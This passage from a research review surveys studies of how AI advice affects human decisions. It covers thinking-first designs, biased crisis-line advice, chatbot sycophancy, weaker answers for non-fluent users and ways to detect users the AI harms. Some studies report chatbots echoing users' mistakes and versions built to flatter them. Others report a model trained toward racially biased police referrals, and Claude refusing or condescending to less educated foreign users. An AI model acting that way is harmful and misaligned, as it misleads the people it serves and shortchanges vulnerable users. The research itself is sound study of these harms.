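| No AI | 42 | 49 | 40 |
| AI with explanation | 56 | 8 | 72 |
| AI with explanation, thinking first | 57 | 27 | 67 |

Thinking first reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but people without AI still did far better on those questions. It also seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points on the questions where the AI was right, which almost cancelled the benefit. If people behaved the same way however accurate the AI was, thinking first would raise their overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

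Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy effortful thought. On the questions where the AI was wrong, the share who got the whole decision right, including the replacement, looked like this:

| Participants | Without thinking first (%) | With thinking first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoy effortful thought more | 2 | 11 |
| Enjoy effortful thought less | 3 | 6 |

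The evidence that thinking-first designs help mainly people who like to think is thin. They have that reputation because only the first group's gain was statistically significant, but the gains of nine and three points differ by only about one and a half standard errors, so the two groups may have benefited equally. Both groups also got much better at spotting the right ingredient, the first going from 8% to 29% and the second from 9% to 26%. Over all questions, including those where the AI was right, thinking first did not significantly change either group's accuracy.

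People tend to dislike these designs. Participants found the AI more complex to use when it made them think first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and worsen performance.

Thinking first helps little when the AI is much better than the user. That may be why doctors who had to answer first in the chatbot trial by Everett and colleagues did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first might help more with a weaker AI, or with doctors who know more than the AI. *AI Watchdog* adds that thinking-first designs have apparently not been tested as a defence against manipulative chatbots in longer conversations.

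### Instructions and neutral flags

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) found a large effect of wording alone. In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public responded to eight calls to a fictional crisis line. Each call described a man in a mental health emergency, and the participant chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American, and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

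Some participants got no AI advice, and others got advice from a language model. For some of those who got advice, the researchers had trained the model to recommend calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction to call the police or a flag saying that the call carried a risk of violence.

Without AI, participants showed no significant bias. When the biased model gave instructions, the odds that clinicians would call the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for others. For members of the public, the figures were 1.55 and 1.72. When the same model gave flags instead, none of these differences was significant.

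Flags limited the biased model's influence largely because people ignored them. An instruction from the biased model multiplied the odds that a clinician would call the police by 2.82. For someone who would otherwise call the police 30% of the time, that raises the rate to about 55%. A flag multiplied the odds by 0.87, indistinguishable from no effect. But flags also weakened the unbiased model's influence, with the odds ratio falling from 2.74 to 1.57 among clinicians and from 2.87 to 1.18 among the public.

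Adam and colleagues did not score decisions as right or wrong, so they can't tell which participants became less accurate. Clinicians and members of the public responded to the biased instructions in much the same way, so expertise gave little protection. The wording mattered most to the men in crisis, since involving the police may put a non-violent person at risk.

### When users bring their mistakes to a chatbot

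Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examined this with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. In each of four survival scenarios, participants ranked items by importance, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, then gave a final ranking. The researchers compared the rankings with those of experts.

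People's initial rankings contained an average of 2.2 mistakes, meaning items that the experts would not have chosen. Each additional mistake was associated with about 0.26 more mistakes in the AI's advice. The larger the share of a person's mistakes that reappeared in the advice, the worse their final ranking tended to be. Training people to ask for criticism and keep their own assumptions out of their prompts made GPT-4o less likely to put wrong items in the same positions as the user had, but it did not reduce the overall share of mistakes that reappeared.

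Koyuturk and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their experiment had no group without AI. Some mistakes may also have reappeared because they were easy to make, and GPT-4o would have made them anyway. The comparison by Everett and colleagues is better evidence of copying, because it includes advice that GPT-4 gave without seeing a doctor's answers. That advice contained all of the doctor's proposed next steps in 24% of sampled cases, compared with 52% when GPT-4 had seen the doctor's answers.

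An AI that copies some of its users' answers doesn't necessarily turn a gain into a loss. In the invented example for the switching formula, the expert loses 2.2 points and the novice gains 13.2 with an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the AI drops half of its disagreements with them, whether or not it was right to disagree, it will correct half as many of their mistakes and contradict half as many of their right answers. The expert's loss then shrinks to 1.1 points, and the novice's gain falls to 6.6. Sycophancy of this simple kind takes the most help away from the people who most need correcting, but they still do no worse than they would alone.

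An AI assistant could also harm a user by, for example, making her so sure of a mistake that she stops looking for it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with help from a chatbot. A highly sycophantic version reinforced their misconceptions and led to poor results, and most of them did not notice the sycophancy.

### Does sycophancy make decisions worse?

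The largest experiment on this question had more reassuring results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or estimate a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then either decided without AI or first talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Some participants got a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

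Even the ordinary version was sycophantic, with about 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Yet the chatbot brought the choices of people who began on opposite sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If they had simply absorbed its support, they should have ended up further apart. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82% expected the chatbot to push choices apart.

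The more sycophantic version brought people together less than the ordinary version did, but it left them no further apart than people who had no chatbot. This is most likely because both versions gave users enough new information to outweigh the flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary version improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

The chatbot moved choices away from initial leanings more among people who used AI at least weekly than among others, so frequent users were not more vulnerable. They may be better at getting useful information from a chatbot, although people who choose to use AI often could differ in many other ways.

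Moving away from an initial leaning is not always an improvement, since the leaning may have been right. Only seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer, and some people could have done worse on those even if the average improved. Each person had only three or four conversations with each version, too few to identify anyone who was harmed.

Real users may defend their beliefs more stubbornly than these participants did. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated patients who insisted on a wrong diagnosis while still giving the relevant facts. Their insistence lowered the accuracy of six models by about 7 to 39 percentage points, with the largest drops among the weaker models. When a separate model read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis, accuracy recovered by about 10 to 39 points in most cases, so the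 conversations still contained much of the necessary information. The six models are now old, and a language model played the patients, so these figures are a poor guide to how often real patients are misled.

### Do some users get worse answers?

A chatbot may also answer less accurately because of who the user appears to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short invented biography of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little schooling or a non-native speaker of English. The drop was smaller on science questions, and it was not significant for GPT-4 when the biography described a less educated user.

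Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions that came without a biography. In one refusal, it told a user that the terminology seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village. The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves this way. But a chatbot that remembers past conversations could learn the same facts gradually.

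Newer tests suggest that part of the problem remains, though they vary the wording of questions rather than the information the model has about the user. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite test questions in the style of beginning English learners with eight different native languages. GPT-5.2's accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 85.7% to 68.8–73.7%, depending on the native language. Severe typing errors in otherwise standard English lowered it only to 80.8%.

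The rewriting may have removed details that the models needed, which would exaggerate the effect. This could have happened with the knowledge questions, where all four models tested lost a lot of accuracy. It is a less convincing explanation for the instruction-following test, where GPT-5.2 fell from 78% to 64% but DeepSeek-V3.2's score barely changed, so the rewritten text must have kept enough of the meaning for DeepSeek to follow the instructions.

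*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found a similar gap in writing tasks. The study tested 34 models with downloadable weights on about 191,000 prompts, adapted from real ones to vary in fluency. The models mirrored users' weaker vocabulary and organisation, though not their spelling mistakes, and gave substantially worse responses to the least fluent prompts.

So people who write weaker English probably still get worse answers from fairly recent models. It is less clear whether current models treat someone differently merely for mentioning little schooling or a foreign background, because neither of the newer papers tested that.

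None of these three papers measured how people did with and without AI, so they don't show whether worse answers harmed anyone. The people most at risk may be those who know their subject well but write English poorly. Suppose a user would answer 75% of questions correctly alone, can't tell the AI's good advice from its bad, and adopts its answer in half of their disagreements. If her errors and the AI's are independent, an AI that is right 86% of the time raises her accuracy by 5.5 points. If her English reduces the AI's accuracy to 70%, she loses 2.5 points instead. Someone who would score 50% alone still gains ten points from the less accurate answers.

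## Can a deployed system detect the users it is harming?

An AI system in everyday use could detect some of the people whose decisions it makes worse, but only if its operator supplements the ordinary records with the right answers to at least some cases and data on how each user does without the AI. The studies below are all experiments or reanalyses of old data, and none of them identified harmed users in a working system.

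### What the logs show

Most systems can log how often a user agrees with the AI or overrides it, and how long she takes. If she has to answer before seeing the advice, the system can also log which answers she changes. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) lists other signals researchers have used, such as how quickly people accept a suggestion and how long they look at it.

None of these shows whether a user's trust is wise. Two hypothetical users each handle 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right in 90 of them.

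| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 90 | 82 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 2 | 10 |
| Overrules right advice | 0 | 8 |
| Overrules wrong advice | 8 | 0 |
| Agrees with the AI | 92 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 98 | 82 |

Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One user accepts all 90 right answers and 2 of the 10 wrong ones, and so gets 98 cases right. A second user accepts 82 of the right answers and all 10 wrong ones, and gets 82 cases right. If each would get 90 right alone, the AI helps the first user by eight points and harms the second by eight. Both agree with the AI 92% of the time, so nobody could tell from that rate which user was harmed without knowing the right answers. Researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate, as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes, so they usually judge reliance by whether the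 advice was right.

More detailed records might help reveal which users rely too much on a chatbot. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged every click, scroll, keystroke and pause as 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave planted false information. People who kept more of the errors in a travel plan tended to paste five or six long passages a minute without editing them, while those who kept fewer tended to paste one to three and often revised them. People who read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot also tended to rely on it less.

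Over-reliance can look like careful checking in a log. In one pattern, from a task that involved ranking survival equipment, nine of the people who relied too much on the chatbot paused for a long time, then typed and retyped questions to it. One participant reported raising objections and being convinced by the chatbot's replies.

Liu and colleagues say they had too little data to build a detector. Only 18 of the 54 groups of similar behaviour that passed their checks were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance. Time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could also produce these behaviours. *TutorTrace* (2026) applies a similar idea to students learning to program. The goal is to recognise in real time when a student is passive and about to ask an AI tutor for too much help. That could be useful to a teacher, but a student who depends on the tutor does not necessarily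 do worse.

### Four ways to find out more

| Method | Data needed | Main cost | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a first answer before the advice | First answer, advice, final answer, and the right answer for a sample of cases | Extra time on every case | No dangerous delay in urgent cases |
| Give test cases with known answers | Archived cases, including some that the AI gets wrong | Users' time, and experts' time to settle the answers | No planted errors in live patient care |
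| Withhold advice at random | Which cases had advice, and the right answer with and without it | Hundreds of cases per user, and any benefit lost | Only while it is uncertain whether the advice helps |
| Link decisions to later outcomes | Later test results, loan repayments or court records | Long waits and missing outcomes | Privacy of the people in those records |

Recording people's answers before they see the advice shows which decisions the advice changed and, once the right answers are known, which changes were harmful. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, analysed an earlier experiment of this kind, in which people estimated how likely defendants were to break their release terms. In 36% of predictions, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm's estimate made people's estimates worse in 32% of those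 cases, or about one in nine of all predictions. Answering first can also change how people use the advice, and this method misses any harm from people looking less carefully.

An employer can test users on cases whose right answers are already known. It can select old cases that experts have settled and the AI got wrong, then have users work through them with the AI's advice. Deliberate errors are acceptable in training, but never in advice about a real patient, because a misled doctor could injure the patient. Hiding a test case in a hospital's normal queue is also risky, because it takes time from real patients and staff might act on it. But if users know they are being tested, they may check the advice more carefully than usual.

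Withholding advice at random is the most direct way to measure the effect of assistance, and the measured effect includes harm from careless looking. If the AI works, withholding its advice makes users' decisions less accurate. In an experiment by Noti and Chen, people who got advice on every case had an average squared error of 0.230, compared with 0.245 for people who got it on about a third of cases, chosen at random. A hospital could justify withholding advice only while doctors are unsure whether it helps and care without it meets the normal standard.

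Withholding advice can also distort the measurement of its effect. Noti and Chen found that people who happened to get advice less often followed it more closely when they did get it. As with the colonoscopy software, any loss of skill will make the AI look more helpful than it is.

Linking decisions to outcomes can show which answers were right without extra work for users. A biopsy may settle whether a scan showed cancer, and a loan is eventually repaid or not. But an outcome doesn't show what the user would have decided without advice, so the system also needs to record users' answers before they see the advice or withhold advice at random. Many outcomes also remain unknown. A patient whom a doctor wrongly sends home may go to another hospital, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

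### How many users would a detector get wrong?

Suppose a user takes 20 test cases in which her first answer is right and the AI's advice is wrong, and she switches in six of them. Her measured harmful-switch rate is 30%, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20) = 0.102

or about 10 percentage points. Her true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI contradicted a user's right answer in 13% of cases, so a tester would need about 150 ordinary cases to get 20 in which this happens. If the tester picks only cases that the AI gets wrong, 25 are enough for a user who is right on 80% of them.

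Whether the AI harms a user depends on how often it corrects her as well as on her harmful-switch rate, which is how often she gives up a right answer when the AI's is wrong. Suppose she is right 85% of the time alone, the AI is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and she accepts half of the advice that would correct her. At a harmful-switch rate of 30%, the switching formula gives a gain in accuracy of 0.9 percentage points. At 40%, which is one standard error higher with twenty test cases, it gives a loss of 0.8 points. Twenty cases are enough to identify a user who accepts nearly all bad advice, but too few to tell whether the AI helps or harms this one.

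Now suppose the AI harms 100 of its 1,000 users, and a detector has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed users | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other users | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 people flagged, or 31%, are harmed users. The detector is also hard to build because individual results are so noisy. If every harmed user lost four percentage points of accuracy with the AI and everyone else gained four, an employer could reach 80% on both measures by flagging everyone who scored lower with the AI. But if users are typically right 80% of the time, the employer would need about 140 cases with the AI and 140 without it from each user, all with known answers.

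If the employer takes the AI away from all 260 flagged people, 80 of them do better and 180 lose a tool that was not harming them. If the AI lowered the harmed users' results by four points and raised the others' by four, the 260 would do worse on average than if they had all kept it. Taking it away raises their average only if the average loss among the harmed users is more than 2.25 times the average gain among the others.

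A second test is a better response. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag 64 of the 80 harmed users again and 36 of the 180 others. Of the 100 users flagged twice, 64 are then harmed, but the two tests together miss 36 of the original 100 harmed users.

### Fitting the assistance to the user

A system might avoid some harm by predicting when advice will help and showing it only then, without identifying which users are harmed. Noti and Chen trained a model to do this with 6,250 estimates from 250 participants in an earlier experiment. The model used the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first estimate to predict whether the algorithm's estimate was more accurate than the person's. They tested it on new defendants with 1,096 new participants, online workers who each judged 50 cases.

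| When people saw advice | Average squared error | Law-abiding defendants rated high-risk (%) | Violators rated low-risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 | 52.6 | 36.3 |
| Always | 0.230 | 38.0 | 41.8 |
| At random | 0.245 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| When the model predicted it would help | 0.219 | 22.9 | 51.4 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.175 | 19.6 | 37.5 |

Showing advice selectively reduced the average error, even compared with always showing it. But people given selective advice missed 51% of the defendants who went on to break their release terms, while people given no advice missed 36%. Whether the additional misses outweigh the large drop in false alarms depends on how bad each mistake is. The accuracy figures also cover only defendants whom courts had released, because no one can observe whether the others would have broken their release terms (the selective labels problem).

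The model in this experiment assessed one estimate at a time and did not use the user's track record. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a tool that does. Modiste starts with no information about a user, tries different kinds of support, records her mistakes, and increasingly chooses whatever has worked best for her on similar cases. If an AI harms her decisions on one topic, Modiste should gradually stop showing her that AI's output on that topic.

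Bhatt and colleagues tested personalised support on 80 new users. On an image task, the better of two versions of the tool led to significantly fewer errors than any fixed kind of support. However, they had selectively blurred the images so that each kind of support would fail on different animals, which is ideal for personalisation. On exam questions, where people could work alone or see a language model's answer, personalised support did better than no AI but no better than always showing the answer. Only five or ten people tried each version, and the comparison used their last ten decisions. The tool also has to be given the right answer immediately after every decision, and radiologists and judges rarely have it that soon.

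Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test on new users in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used decisions from 142 people choosing between two exercise plans for fictional clients to learn which of four kinds of support worked best in each situation: no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation on request. They then tested the resulting rules on 316 new people and again on 964.

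In both experiments, people were more accurate with the learned rules than when they saw a recommendation and explanation on every question. But the rules depended on knowing whether the AI was right, and they worked mostly by withholding its advice when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that assuming this knowledge is unrealistic. A system that knew its recommendation was wrong could have recommended the other plan, since there were only two.

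In the original data, people who enjoy effortful thought looked at the recommendation 52% of the time when it was optional, compared with 21% for everyone else. Making advice optional could therefore deprive some people of help they need.

More recent work adjusts the assistance to how much the user trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases. After each one, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

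The AI gave reasons for its answer when people's trust was low, and reasons the answer might be wrong when their trust was high. With new participants, these changes reduced wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice by up to 38%. Giving the same explanations in every case worked less well. The figures are for cases in which the person and the AI disagreed, and only 20 to 30 people tried each version. The explanations could also have changed people's trust, and therefore which cases counted as low-trust or high-trust.

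High trust is not a sign of harm in these data. Alone, the doctors were right 74% of the time and the AI 71%. If their errors were independent, the acceptance rates above imply that the AI raised accuracy by roughly 5 points when trust was high and 4 when it was low. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from how people used the AI, instead of asking them to report it, but the inferences were not accurate enough. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* suggests adapting the assistance to each person's behaviour as they work.

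All of these results are averages. Some people may have done worse with the adapted assistance than they would have alone, so the experiments don't show whether it reduced the number of harmed users.

### Combining judgements instead of giving advice

Users can't switch to an AI's wrong answer if they never see it. Berger and colleagues propose an alternative in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

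Berger and colleagues simulated this method with the human and AI answers in their ten datasets. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (about 4.5 on average). The table shows what happened to the first person's answers per 100 cases, calculated from the study's averages.

| | AI as adviser | Separate judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 7.1 | 14.9 |
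| Right answers overturned | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Net gain | 4.5 | 8.0 |

(The gap between the two net gains is a little smaller than the researchers' own estimate because these averages are rounded.)

The method overturns right answers more than twice as often as advice does, but it does better overall because it also corrects twice as many wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, separate judgements were about 12 points less accurate than judgements made with advice, so the method is a poor choice if the AI makes many mistakes or if one kind of mistake is disastrous.

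The method did better than advice at every level of skill, by 8 points for the weakest third, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the strongest third. The figure for the strongest third may be too high, because Berger and colleagues ranked people by the same unassisted answers they used in the simulation. But when the second person came from the weakest third, the method did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice.

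The second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which would be expensive in a hospital. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the people with advice had no colleague to settle difficult cases. A live trial could give both groups the same amount of expert time. Another advantage of the method is that it continually records how people do without AI. An employer could use those records to notice a loss of skill, which the method would also make less likely.

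### Distress and age in consumer chatbots

Companies that run consumer chatbots have a different problem, which is to recognise users who are in distress, emotionally dependent on the chatbot or under age. These people may need protection even if the chatbot has never made their decisions worse.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a way to find emotional over-reliance in conversations with companion chatbots. It looks for signs that a person's use has become compulsive, started to exclude other sources of support, or reduced their autonomy, rather than defining how much emotional support from an AI is too much. The researchers checked these categories against human judgement and applied them to users' chat histories over many sessions.

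False alarms are an even bigger problem when detecting serious distress, because it is rarer. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It will flag 900 of them along with 9,990 other people. Offering everyone flagged a helpline number does little harm, but calling the police on them all could do a great deal. Similarly, a company that guesses users' ages will wrongly restrict some adults and miss some children.

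### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Companies must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of this tendency and to disregard or override the output.

This obligation does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and the courts. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, and only one standard had appeared by October. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes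 were mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time.

Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, but it doesn't require companies to measure whether users do worse with the AI. A company might comply by providing a warning and some training, but training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors. Article 14 also doesn't require companies to randomly withhold the AI or regularly run test cases, which would reveal more about whether it harms users.

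### Privacy, consent and unequal treatment

A record of who follows bad advice shows who makes mistakes, so an employer could use it to decide promotions or dismissals. Monitoring could also cause some of the harm it is meant to find if people ignore good advice because they fear being seen to rely on it, as freelance workers did in Almog's study. Keeping the results from managers, or letting only the user see them, might reduce this problem.

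Users should know what the system records, whether it sometimes withholds advice, and what will happen if it flags them. Consent is less meaningful when someone could lose her job for refusing. Patients and defendants also have a stake, because withholding advice affects decisions about them even if they never use the software.

Users also differ in how much control they want. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) reports on a system that estimated users' mental state and offered help without being asked. Several participants began waiting for its help, and some were frustrated when it didn't come. Participants differed on when it should step in, so a single rule would suit some of them badly.

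A detector can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. If it treats long pauses as a warning sign, it may wrongly flag people who read slowly or are working in a second language. If their employer then removes the AI, those users lose a useful tool. Checking for this means comparing the rates of false alarms and missed cases between groups, which may require sensitive data such as users' first language or disabilities.

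The people affected by the decisions may also be treated unequally. In Noti and Chen's experiment, participants made harsher errors about Black defendants than white ones in every condition, even though the algorithm's inputs did not include race. On an index where zero means equal treatment, this gap was 0.094 without advice, 0.152 when participants always saw advice, and 0.145 when they saw it selectively. Showing advice selectively made the estimates more accurate overall but removed little of the extra disparity that came with advice.
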